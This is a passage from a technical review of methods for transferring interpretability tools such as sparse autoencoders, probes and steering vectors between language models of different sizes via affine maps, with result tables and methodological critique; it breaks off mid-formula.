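Researchers mostly connect language models by direct matching, which fits an affine map to the activations rather than to a task. Chen and colleagues took this approach furthest, using their maps to transfer whole SAEs as well as probes and steering vectors between models.

Two models need a map between them even when they have the same shape. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe built for one can be applied to the other unchanged. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, probes trained on trivia questions at layer 25 averaged 96.6 on their own model but only 48.0 on the other, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers instead described each activation by its similarity to 300 reference activations, the transferred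 probes averaged 94.0, so the layers did hold matching information. They differed in their coordinates, which an affine map can convert.

### Two maps trained together

Chen and colleagues used three pairs of models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In each pair they fixed one layer of the smaller model and used SVCCA to choose a layer of the larger one. The chosen layer was within two layers of the one predicted by relative depth. They fitted the map on activations from the first 180,000 texts of OpenWebText, using up to 512 tokens per text, or 128 for Gemma to save computation. For Gemma this gives at most 23 million tokens, or 10,000 for each of the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions, so a good fit can't be explained by having too few examples. They left out special tokens and tested the map on the next 1,000 texts.

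Let $h_A$ be the smaller model's activation for a token and $h_B$ the larger model's activation for the same token. The upward and downward maps are

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = M_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = M_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow,$$

and Chen and colleagues trained them together to minimise

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\uparrow(h_A),\,h_B\bigr) + \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\downarrow(h_B),\,h_A\bigr)\\ &+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\,h_A\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\,h_B\bigr),\end{aligned}$$

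where MSE is the mean squared difference between the entries of two vectors. The top line is direct matching in both directions. The bottom line penalises a vector for not returning to where it started after going to the other model's space and back, so it pushes each map to undo the other.

With the top line alone, each map would be an ordinary least-squares fit with an exact solution. The bottom line ties the maps together, so the researchers trained them by gradient descent for two passes over the data. They tried several values of $\alpha$, and 1 gave a good balance across all the directions they wanted to use. To save computation, they did not train on next-token prediction.

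The two maps can't fully undo each other. Mapping a 2B activation into the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions and back can recover it exactly, but mapping a 9B activation into the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions loses any information that the smaller space can't represent.

### The smaller model sets the limit

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by joining the models at the chosen layers and measuring the next-token loss. This is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The last two columns of the table are for round trips, in which the activation goes into the other model's space and back without passing through any of that model's layers.

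| Models (A, B) | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | A, round trip | B, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The six joined networks still predict text, but none does better than the smaller model alone. When the small model feeds the large one, the large model's later layers can only use what the small model's early layers extracted from the text, because a linear map adds no information. When the large model feeds the small one, the richer activation has to fit into fewer dimensions, and the small model's last few layers have to turn it into a prediction. Chen and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to differences in how the two models use their activation spaces.

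For GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, the limit explains the result almost completely, since the joined network's loss of 3.08 is close to the small model's 3.07. It doesn't explain the Gemma result, where the 2B model feeding the 9B model reached a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model. If the losses use natural logarithms, the rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5. Much of that drop must come from the map itself, which is surprising because the Gemma models learned from a common teacher and the chosen layers are at nearly the same relative depth.

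Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back hardly changes the smaller model's loss. This is weak evidence that the two models represent things alike, because almost any linear map into a larger space can be reversed. The round trip is a harder test for the larger 9B model, whose activations must be compressed into 2,304 dimensions. Its loss rose only from 2.36 to 2.66, so those dimensions can hold most of the information its later layers use.

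### Turning one model's SAE into another's

Suppose we have an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and want one for layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. We could map the larger model's activations to the smaller model's space, run the SAE on them, and map the output back. Because both maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a single new SAE for the larger model.

To see why, write out how an SAE computes its strengths. Feature $i$ has a detection direction $e_i$ and an offset $c_i$, and the SAE computes

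$$f_i(x) = \sigma\bigl(e_i^\top x + c_i\bigr), \qquad x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero, either by keeping only the few largest or by dropping everything below a threshold. Substituting the down-mapped activation for $x$ and mapping the result up gives

$$M_\uparrow\Bigl(b + \sum_i \sigma\bigl(e_i^\top (M_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) + c_i\bigr)\,d_i\Bigr) + b_\uparrow.$$

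Collecting terms turns this back into the form of an SAE, now with

$$e_i' = M_\downarrow^\top e_i, \quad c_i' = c_i + e_i^\top b_\downarrow, \quad d_i' = M_\uparrow d_i, \quad b' = M_\uparrow b + b_\uparrow.$$

The matrices transform the feature directions, while the constants $b_\uparrow$ and $b_\downarrow$ only shift the offsets. Feature 500 of the old SAE becomes feature 500 of the new one, with new directions for detecting and writing it. The maps should also undo each other. If the original SAE reconstructed its inputs perfectly, the new one would return $T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B))$, which needs to be close to $h_B$.

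A linear map can't produce more dimensions than it takes in. Every new direction $d_i'$ is $M_\uparrow$ times a vector of 2,304 numbers, so these directions span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, however many features the SAE has. The same limit applies to the detection directions. A transferred SAE therefore can't detect anything that the 9B model represents only in the remaining 1,280 or more dimensions, and its features can't write there either.

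Chen and colleagues measured how well the transferred SAEs work without further training. The table compares each one with the original on the smaller model. Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the loss increase is how much the next-token loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activation.

| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Loss increase, original | Loss increase, transferred |
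|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs do better than random ones but much worse than the originals. For Pythia, the transferred SAE leaves more than half the variance unexplained and raises the larger model's loss from 3.14 to about 5.3. An SAE with errors this large is not a reliable description of the larger model.

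The researchers attribute part of the error to the missing dimensions. The round trips suggest that this is the smaller part, at least for Pythia and GPT-2. A round trip has the same limit on dimensions, yet it raised the larger model's loss by only 0.15 for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2. Adding the original SAEs' own errors brings these increases to 0.51 and 0.12, far below the 2.16 and 0.96 in the table. The rest more likely arises because the SAE learned from the smaller model's real activations, and the larger model's activations probably still differ from those after the downward map. For Gemma, the same sum gives 0.80, close to the measured 0.85, so the two errors may account for most of the increase there.

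### A head start for training

A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues initialized the larger model's SAE with the transferred one instead of random values, then continued training on the larger model's activations, which removes the limit on dimensions. They tried this on the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs.

In the Pythia experiments, transferred SAEs reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than SAEs trained from scratch. This includes the computation for fitting the maps, about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, against $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for a full training run of an SAE with 32,000 features. Feature directions also moved less during training than they did from a random start, which suggests that the transfer had already put many of them near their final positions.

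There is a net saving only if the smaller model's SAE is already available or is wanted anyway, because training it takes about $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, more than the largest possible saving of about $6 \times 10^{16}$. The estimates are for activations already stored on disk, so they exclude the computation needed to run the models.

For small dictionaries, the maps take more computation than they save. The researchers found that the new SAE tends to inherit features that never become active. They had switched off the part of training that normally revives such features, to make the amount of computation easier to estimate, and they suspect that restoring it would help.

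The advantage also seems to shrink with longer training. They fitted curves in which the reconstruction error falls as a power of computation, and the exponent was smaller from the transferred start (0.14 against 0.16 for Pythia, 0.10 against 0.15 for GPT-2). The curves are rough because the fit ignores the error that training can't remove. Still, they suggest that the transferred start mainly saves time early on.

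### Moving a probe

A probe needs only one of the two maps. To use the smaller model's probe $w_A$ on the larger model, we map the larger model's activation down and apply the probe:

$$w_A^\top (M_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) = (M_\downarrow^\top w_A)^\top h_B + w_A^\top b_\downarrow.$$

The result is a probe on the larger model with direction $M_\downarrow^\top w_A$, and the constant only shifts its threshold. This is easy to get wrong because moving a probe up to the larger model uses the downward map. A steering vector is added to an activation, so it moves up through $M_\uparrow$ instead. Sadeghi and Becker tested the wrong rule as a control and concluded that probes and steering vectors each transfer well only under their own rule.

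Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and tested them on eight datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. Most of the probes were sparse, meaning they used only a few SAE features. To choose these, they compared each feature's average strength on texts where the answer was yes and texts where it was no, and kept the $k$ features with the largest difference, for $k$ from 1 to 50. They then ran the larger model, mapped its activations into the smaller model's space, and read the same $k$ features.

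On most of the datasets, the smaller model's probe worked on the larger model without retraining, scoring well above a probe built on random features. The exceptions were the datasets for identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the larger model, using the same transferred features, brought it close to a native probe on nearly all the datasets, including those two. The transferred features therefore contained the necessary information, but the original probe weighted them poorly for those two tasks. GPT-2 gave similar results, with the same two exceptions.

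An ordinary probe on the full activation, trained on Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-160M's down-mapped activations, was also about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160M. So it seems sensible to try a transferred probe first, and to retrain it if labelled examples are available. Transferring the probe requires no activations from the larger model beyond those used to fit the map.

### Which features survive

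An SAE's average error doesn't show the large differences between its features. To score each feature, Chen and colleagues multiplied its strength at a token by how much its direction raises the score of the token that comes next. They then correlated this product between the two models over many tokens. The correlation is high if the feature is active in the same places in both models and raises the scores of the same next tokens.

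They also sorted the features into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote each sentence in a set five times, keeping the grammar, punctuation and small words but replacing the content words with unrelated ones. In one example, a sentence about Arizona's system and its anomalies became one about broccoli's texture. Features active in all six versions counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. The sorting is rough, since a feature that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural because "But" appears in every rewrite.

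In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features transferred either well or badly. The other two model pairs showed a similar pattern. This may mean that larger models use their extra width for more specific meanings, but Chen and colleagues also give a more mundane explanation. Structural features are active more often, so they account for more of the variance, and a map trained to minimise squared error reduces its error more by preserving them. If so, part of the difference comes from how the researchers trained the map rather than from the models, and a rare feature can transfer badly even when the larger model represents it well.

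One can directly check what some features do inside the model. Entropy features, for example, have large directions that the final step, which turns the activation into token scores, maps almost to zero. They affect the model's confidence in its prediction without favouring particular tokens. Chen and colleagues found two of them in GPT-2 small. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, both still had large directions that the final step mapped almost to zero.

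Another type, the attention-deactivation feature, makes a particular attention head attend more to the marker that opens the text. Heads often attend to this marker when no other token is relevant to them, so the feature effectively switches the head off. The researchers found one in GPT-2 small. When they removed its contribution to a head's input, the head attended less to the marker. After the transfer, the feature played the same role for a head in GPT-2 medium. But it also switched on a different head by reducing its attention to the marker, which the researchers call somewhat mysterious. This evidence comes from three features in one pair of models, so it shows that a feature's role can survive a linear map but not how often it does.

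### Across model families

Chen and colleagues state the main limits of this work themselves. Both models in each pair come from the same family and share a tokenizer. They trained the maps only on general web text, so the maps never learned to convert the special markers of chat prompts. The work covers only one layer pair for each pair of models, so the results don't show whether a neighbouring layer would have done worse, or by how much.

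Several researchers have since tried models from different families. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer 44% of the way through each. They fitted the map in each direction separately on 12,800 neutral texts, with a penalty on large weights and no requirement that the maps undo each other. The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that the probes had to classify.

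The probes still kept most of their performance after transfer, because a probe needs the map to be right along only one direction. How much they kept depends on the measure, since the native probes were close to perfect and differences are compressed near the top of the scale. Measured by how far apart the two groups of texts score, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the native separation, not 81 to 91%. Some of this loss may come from the maps rather than the models.

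Different tokenizers cause a more basic problem, because the two models' activations no longer correspond token by token. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) paired each token of the target model with the source model's token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end after it. Tedeschini's master's thesis on Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, kept only passages that both tokenizers split into the same pieces. This makes the matching exact, but long passages rarely qualify, so the thesis used passages of only 32 tokens.

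Gorbett and Jana found that the two models' tokenizers matter a great deal. They used a linear map to convert one model's last activation, then passed the result to another model's output head (the final step that scores every token) to choose the next word. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched exactly had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of the text. At least 67% of tokens matched in the pairs that wrote well, compared with at most 24% in the pairs that failed. Human judges still gave the good pairs an average of only 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for good models on their own.

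Tedeschini reports that hybrids of models from different families lost about as much performance as Chen and colleagues' same-family pairs. However, Tedeschini trained the connector between the two models' SAEs on next-token prediction, and plots in the thesis show the converted activations forming clusters separate from the target model's own activations for the same tokens. Balogh and Jelasity found the same problem in image networks, where a connector trained on the task produced activations that the target network never normally produces. A working hybrid of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the two layers correspond.

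In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) connected two models with different architectures, a Pythia model and RWKV. RWKV is a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. They deliberately chose an easy case, in which both models have 32 layers, the same width and the same tokenizer. They trained one small network, with an encoder and a decoder for each model, and used it for all 32 layers, adjusting only the average and spread of each layer's activations.

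The combined models answered multiple-choice questions, but none matched Pythia's accuracy, and their predictions got much worse on Wikipedia text, which the connector had not seen in training. When five Pythia layers fed 27 RWKV layers, accuracy was not significantly different from RWKV's, so the weaker model again seems to have set the limit. Because the two models have equal depth, the experiment doesn't test whether a linear or near-linear map works between layers at different positions.

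### Sweeping the layer pairs

Csordás and colleagues fitted 1,344 linear maps between two Qwen models, which remains the most complete sweep, and found the best fits between layers at the same relative depth. However, they measured only how well each map predicted the activations. They did not run the rest of the larger model on the predicted activations or transfer any tool between the models.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which studies moving steering vectors from small models to large ones, assumes a layer match rather than testing for one. It pairs layers at similar relative depth because layers at different depths are known to behave differently. It also notes that two arbitrary layers may not hold the same features, and discusses mapping all the source model's layers to a single target layer to address this. Sudakov and colleagues' many-to-many maps follow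 a similar idea.

Gorbett and Jana fitted linear maps at six depths between Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers), using activations for about 1.55 million pairs of tokens from exam questions, and tested the combined models on 100 new questions. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the combined models got every question wrong in both directions. At the last layer, passing Qwen's activations to Llama's output head scored 70%, and passing Llama's activations to Qwen's output head scored 58%, the same as Qwen and Llama scored alone. One layer earlier, the scores were 67% and 0%. They conclude that linear compatibility between models exists only in the last one or two layers and isn't evidence of shared reasoning.

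That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test fed the converted activation straight to the target model's output head, skipping the layers in between. Llama's own activation at layer 16 would probably also produce nonsense if fed directly to the output head, because half the model's computation still remains. A fair test of layer 16 would feed the converted activation into Llama's layer 17 and run the model to the end, as Chen and colleagues did at the layers they tested. Gorbett and Jana also describe the middle-layer maps as fitting the training data to machine precision. A map with about 4,000 inputs per output can't normally fit 1.55 million pairs exactly, so that figure probably measures how accurately the computer solved the equations, not how well the map predicts.

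Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the opposite. Their probes transferred between three model families at layers less than halfway through the network, which would hardly be possible if middle layers had no linear correspondence. The two studies also used different tests, since a probe needs only one direction to be preserved, while generating text needs nearly all of them.

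## Moving steering vectors to a larger or smaller model

A layer match has to meet an additional requirement for steering vectors compared with probes, because the rest of the target model has to respond to the transferred direction.

### Mapping, rescaling and adding the vector

Write the steering vector as $v_A = \bar h_A^{+} - \bar h_A^{-}$, where the plus and minus signs mark the average activations for its two contrasting sets of texts. Mapping both averages into the target model and subtracting gives

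$$(M\bar h_A^{+} + b) - (M\bar h_A^{-} + b) = M v_A.$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so transferring a steering vector takes only the matrix $M$. Chen and colleagues transfer their vectors this way. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* keeps the constant and uses $Mv_A + b$, which adds the same vector $b$ to every steering vector. Vectors for opposite behaviours then no longer point in opposite directions. If $b$ is large, vectors for unrelated behaviours come out nearly parallel.

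The mapped vector also needs a new length, because $M$ may stretch or shrink it and because activations differ in size between models. Chen and colleagues scale it to length 1 and call the result $v$. They then change each activation $h$ at the matched layer to

$$h' = h + (\bar z - v^\top h)\,v,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $v^\top h$ over tokens of text that shows the wanted behaviour. Every token ends up with the same amount of $v$, namely $\bar z$. They measure $\bar z$ afresh in the target model, which takes example texts and the target model's activations on them. With the contrasting texts as well, one could build a native vector directly. The transfer therefore saves little work here, and its main value is as a test of whether the two layers correspond.

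### Why steering is the harder test

Suppose the mapped vector has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction that the target model's later layers respond to. Pushing the activation a distance $s$ along that direction requires adding a vector of length $2s$, which also pushes the activation about $1.7s$ in directions unrelated to the behaviour. The later layers process the whole added vector, and too large a push produces garbled text. A probe with the same error would pick up some irrelevant variation along with the property, which often does little harm.

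A layer can also encode a property that a probe can easily detect but that later layers no longer use. Adding that property's direction at that layer would change little, even with a perfect map. This may be part of why Sadeghi and Becker's steering vectors mostly kept less of their effect than their probes did.

Adding any large vector changes a model's output, so a transferred steering vector can also seem to work for the wrong reason. A fair test therefore needs to compare it with both the target model's native vector and a random vector sent through the same map.

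### Steering Gemma into twenty languages

Chen and colleagues built a language vector for each of 20 European languages from the first 100 sentence pairs (English and the other language) in a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They moved the vectors between layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, in both directions, and ran 163 prompts that did not ask for a particular language. They used a language detector to count the replies in the target language. Without steering, at most 1% of replies were in the target language for each of the 20 languages. The table shows nine of them.

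| Language | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

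In the larger model, the German vector from the 2B model worked almost as well as the native one, while the transferred Greek vector hardly worked. Oddly, the transferred French vector did far better than the native one. It can hardly contain more information about French than the larger model's own activations do, so the native vector probably didn't fail for lack of that information.

The full list of languages supports this. When the languages are sorted by two-letter code, the nine from French to Romanian are consecutive, and none of their native vectors scored above 9% in the 9B model. In the 2B model, the native vectors for the same nine languages scored between 23% and 83%. This looks more like a fault in one batch of runs than a fact about the languages, though Chen and colleagues don't comment on it. The low scores also make the transferred vectors look better by comparison. Averaged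 over all 20 languages, the native vectors scored 32% in the 9B model and the transferred ones 22%. Over the other 11 languages, the averages are 54% and 18%.

For each language, Chen and colleagues divide the transferred vector's score by the native vector's and cap the ratio at 1. The ratios cluster near 0 and 1, so a vector tends to transfer either well or hardly at all. The native vectors used as the baseline seem faulty, which distorts some of the ratios. Latvian counts as a failed transfer to the 9B model although the native vector failed too, and Romanian counts as a perfect one because the transferred vector scored 1% and the native vector 0%.

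The two peaks remain when the vectors move down to the 2B model, where every native vector worked to some degree. The German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese vectors kept at least 80% of the native effect. Nine others kept 15% or less, and only five fell in between.

The six languages that transferred well are all common on the web. Chen and colleagues estimated each language's frequency by running the detector on the sentences of 100,000 OpenWebText pages, and found that more frequent languages transferred better. They fitted the activation map on the same kind of text, most of which is English. Activations on such text hardly vary along the direction that separates Greek from English, so there was little data for learning where the map should send that direction.

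Greek fits this explanation well. Its native vectors worked in both models at the chosen layers, so both layers hold a usable Greek direction. German vectors transferred without trouble through the same map between the same layers. The map is therefore a more likely cause of the failure than the choice of layers, and refitting it on text in many languages would test this directly. The models may also represent rare languages less similarly, which the correlation with frequency can't rule out.

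### Weaker results for format instructions

Chen and colleagues fitted another map between the chat versions of the two Gemma models, at the same layers, and used it to transfer vectors for instructions about the form of an answer. Some transferred vectors worked as well as the native ones and some only improved on no steering, but none worked better than the native ones. Transfer from the smaller model to the larger was generally weak.

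They conjecture that these vectors transferred poorly because of the markers that chat models use to separate the user's turn from the model's. They computed the vectors from the last token of the prompt, near such markers, but the map's training text contained none. The language vectors, by contrast, came from ordinary words. Small samples may also have hurt, because some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, and the transfer does not remove noise from a vector.

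### Fitting the map on the steering examples

One way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar text is to fit the map on the same examples that define the steering vector. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did this for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their map was a least-squares matrix with no constant term. They steered the models' choice between two given answers for seven behaviours. For example, without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave a 62% probability to answers that favoured a quick reward over a larger later one. Its own vector raised this to 91%, and vectors mapped from the other two models raised it to 89% and 90%.

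This close agreement says almost nothing about whether the layers correspond. Put the source model's activations in the rows of a matrix $X_A$ and the target's in $X_B$. The steering vector is a weighted sum of rows, $v_A = a^\top X_A$, and the native vector uses the same weights, $v_B = a^\top X_B$. Each behaviour had at most 1,000 pairs of examples, hence at most 2,000 rows, while the models are at least 3,584 dimensions wide. With fewer rows than dimensions, least squares can normally find a matrix $W$ that fits every row exactly, so that $X_A W = X_B$, and then

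$$a^\top X_A W = a^\top X_B = v_B.$$

The transferred vector is the native vector, apart from numerical error. The same would happen with nearly any pair of layers.

A better test in the same study uses a map fitted on examples for a different behaviour. The table gives the results for happiness, which a language model scored from 0 to 10 in the replies.

| Target | Source | No steering | Native vector | Map from happiness examples | Map from other examples |
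|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Qwen2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
| Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
| Qwen2 | Llama-2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2 | Llama-3.1 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3.1 | Llama-2 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Llama-3.1 | Qwen2 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

When the map came from other examples, much of the effect disappeared in four of the six cases. For fear, five of six scores were within 0.3 of the unsteered model's. Part of the loss may come from weaker steering, because the researchers set the strength by hand for each case and often chose a lower one with this map. The hand-set strengths probably also explain how a transferred vector could beat the native one.

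Maps fitted on other behaviours did much better on the two-answer questions, where they still raised Llama-3.1-8B's preference for quick rewards to 87% and 88%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that different concepts share one linear map, and they found that maps fitted on different behaviours have similar entries. A simpler explanation may be that all seven sets of questions have the same format, so the activations used to fit a map on one set are much like those from the others.

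The same caution applies to the finding that a vector from Qwen2-0.5B can steer Qwen2-7B more strongly than it steers the smaller model. The map used the larger model's activations on the steering examples, so it may account for most of the vector's effect.

According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Oozeer and colleagues' *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) also fitted its maps on the data used to produce the steering vectors, but relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. If a map $T$ is nonlinear, $T(h+v) - T(h)$ depends on the activation $h$, so a single mapped vector is only an approximation.

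### How these studies chose their layers

Huang and colleagues kept their layers fixed and varied only the steering strength. They used layer 13 in both Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2-7B for the two-answer questions. These layers are 41% and 64% of the way through their models, and matching by relative depth or by distance from the last layer would not have paired them. For happiness and fear, they steered 14 layers at once, 14 to 27 in Llama-2 and 10 to 23 in Qwen2. These two ranges start and end at the same distance from the last layer of each model.

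*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* moves steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and gives similar relative depth as its rule for matching layers. However, its list of training runs gives layer 20 for both models, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model. Relative depth would pair layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 32 of the 9B model. The researchers also describe trying various layers and strengths for steering each model with its own vectors, and fitting the map between the models only after finding a layer that worked in each. That would explain the pair, since those layers need not be at the same relative depth. They did not report how transfer changes with the layer.

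Transfer between these unequal depths still appeared to work. On 13 sets of questions with two possible answers, covering traits such as openness, the researchers measured how strongly the 9B model leaned towards one answer under native and under transferred steering. The correlation between the two, averaged over steering strengths, ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. But a transferred vector that did very little could also score well, because the model answers some questions differently from others regardless of steering, and the average includes zero strength, where the two conditions are identical. In a separate test of whether the chat models declined requests, the researchers report that native and transferred vectors had the same effect.

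They got stronger steering by mapping the 2B model's SAE feature strengths, instead of its activations, to the 9B model's activations. They tried this with features for capital letters, dogs and French. They reason that the feature strengths preserve more information than the activations. It may also help that this map has 16,384 inputs, so its outputs can span all 3,584 dimensions of the larger model, while a map from the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions can't.

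*Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) moves steering vectors from large models to small ones using the crudest rule, which pairs layer $n$ with layer $n$. Performance still improved, but this doesn't show that the layers correspond, because the procedure also searched for the best steering strength. The paper leaves finding the right layer map to future work.

The clearest evidence about which layer to use comes from a vector that shortens a model's reasoning by discouraging it from checking its work. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built the vector at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B and used affine maps to move it to three larger Qwen3 models at the same relative depth, about 71%. Vitenko tuned the steering strength, given as a multiple of the activation's length, for each model. The table shows how much shorter the output became on 400 maths questions. The last column is for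 random vectors sent through the same maps, and its figure for the largest model comes from a different set of questions.

| Model | Layer | Strength | Transferred vector | Native vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 31.9% | 26.7% | −6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30.2% | 25.9% | −7.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35.1% | not run | −3.5% |

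The random vectors made the output longer, so the savings don't come from the maps or from the size of the added vector. The comparison with the native vectors is less clean, because Vitenko built those by subtracting averages and the transferred one by editing text descriptions of activations. A vector built by subtraction and moved to the 8B model saved 22.0%, about four fifths of what the native one saved. Accuracy on these questions fell by less than one point in each of the three larger models, but on competition problems it fell by 3 to 6 points.

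Vitenko also tried layers 18 to 30 of the 8B model. Layers 22 to 30, which are 61% to 83% of the way through, gave similar results, so in this case the relative-depth rule only had to give a layer within that wide range. Steering at layer 18 was too weak, so the error to avoid was choosing a layer too early.

### Does the best steering depth carry over as a fraction?

If the best depth for steering were the same fraction of every model, one could find it in a small model and skip the search in a large one. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered the chat versions of both Gemma models with single SAE features linked to refusal. For each feature, they searched for the smallest strength, up to 20, that raised the refusal rate by ten points.

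| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 92% | no usable result |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |

Steering got harder towards the end of both the 2B and 9B models. Layer 20 was easier to steer in the 9B model, where it is near the middle, than in the 2B model. These results fit matching layers by relative depth better than matching them by number.

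The two failures at late layers seem to have different causes, though. At layer 24 of the 2B model, activations were about 2.5 times as large as at layer 22 (188 against 75). Khan and colleagues scaled their steering strengths by activation size, so steering was also about 2.5 times as strong, and the output became incoherent. At layer 36 of the 9B model, many features needed more than the largest strength available. Neither failure shows that a well-chosen strength would fail at that depth, because the steering was too strong in the first case and too weak in the second.

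Other results support the importance of steering strength. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) steered a 28-layer model at every layer and scaled the push to the size of each layer's activations. The effect was strongest at layer 26, 93% of the way through, a relative depth at which the 2B Gemma model had collapsed. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that the best layers for steering a speech model were 10 to 16, in the middle of the network, and that deeper layers needed less strength. The paper's explanation is that fewer blocks rescale a vector added late, so the same push has more effect.

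These peaks come from different behaviours and models, so they can't show whether one behaviour has the same best depth in a small and a large model. The Gemma results come closest, but they leave out the 9B model's layers between 48% and 86% depth. That range includes layer 32, which matches the 2B model's layer 20 in relative depth, and layer 33, where Chen and colleagues steered.

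## Matching individual features across models

The methods so far give two layers a single score, or convert one into the other with a single map, although each layer holds thousands of features. Layers can also be matched through their individual features. One trains separate SAEs at many layers of both models, finds each feature's closest match in the other model, and builds the layer map by counting the matches between each pair of layers. Chen and colleagues transferred an SAE through a linear map, whereas this approach trains each model's SAEs independently.

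### Pairing features by correlation

Features of two models have directions in different spaces, so one can't compare the directions. But if both models process the same text, every feature yields a list of strengths, one per token, and two features that respond to the same thing should be active on the same tokens. Let $f_i(t)$ be the strength of source feature $i$ on token $t$, and $g_j(t)$ the strength of target feature $j$. The score for feature $i$ is

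$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[(f_i(t)-\mu_i)(g_j(t)-\nu_j)\bigr]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $f_i$, and $\nu_j$ and $\tau_j$ are those of $g_j$. This is the maximum pairwise correlation, and the maximum runs over every feature at every layer of the target model. The models can have different widths, but they need the same tokenizer. The score is also one-way, since feature $i$'s best partner may correlate better with some other source feature.

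To get a layer map, one counts where the partners are. If source layer $l$ has $N_l$ features, the share of them whose best partner lies in target layer $m$ is

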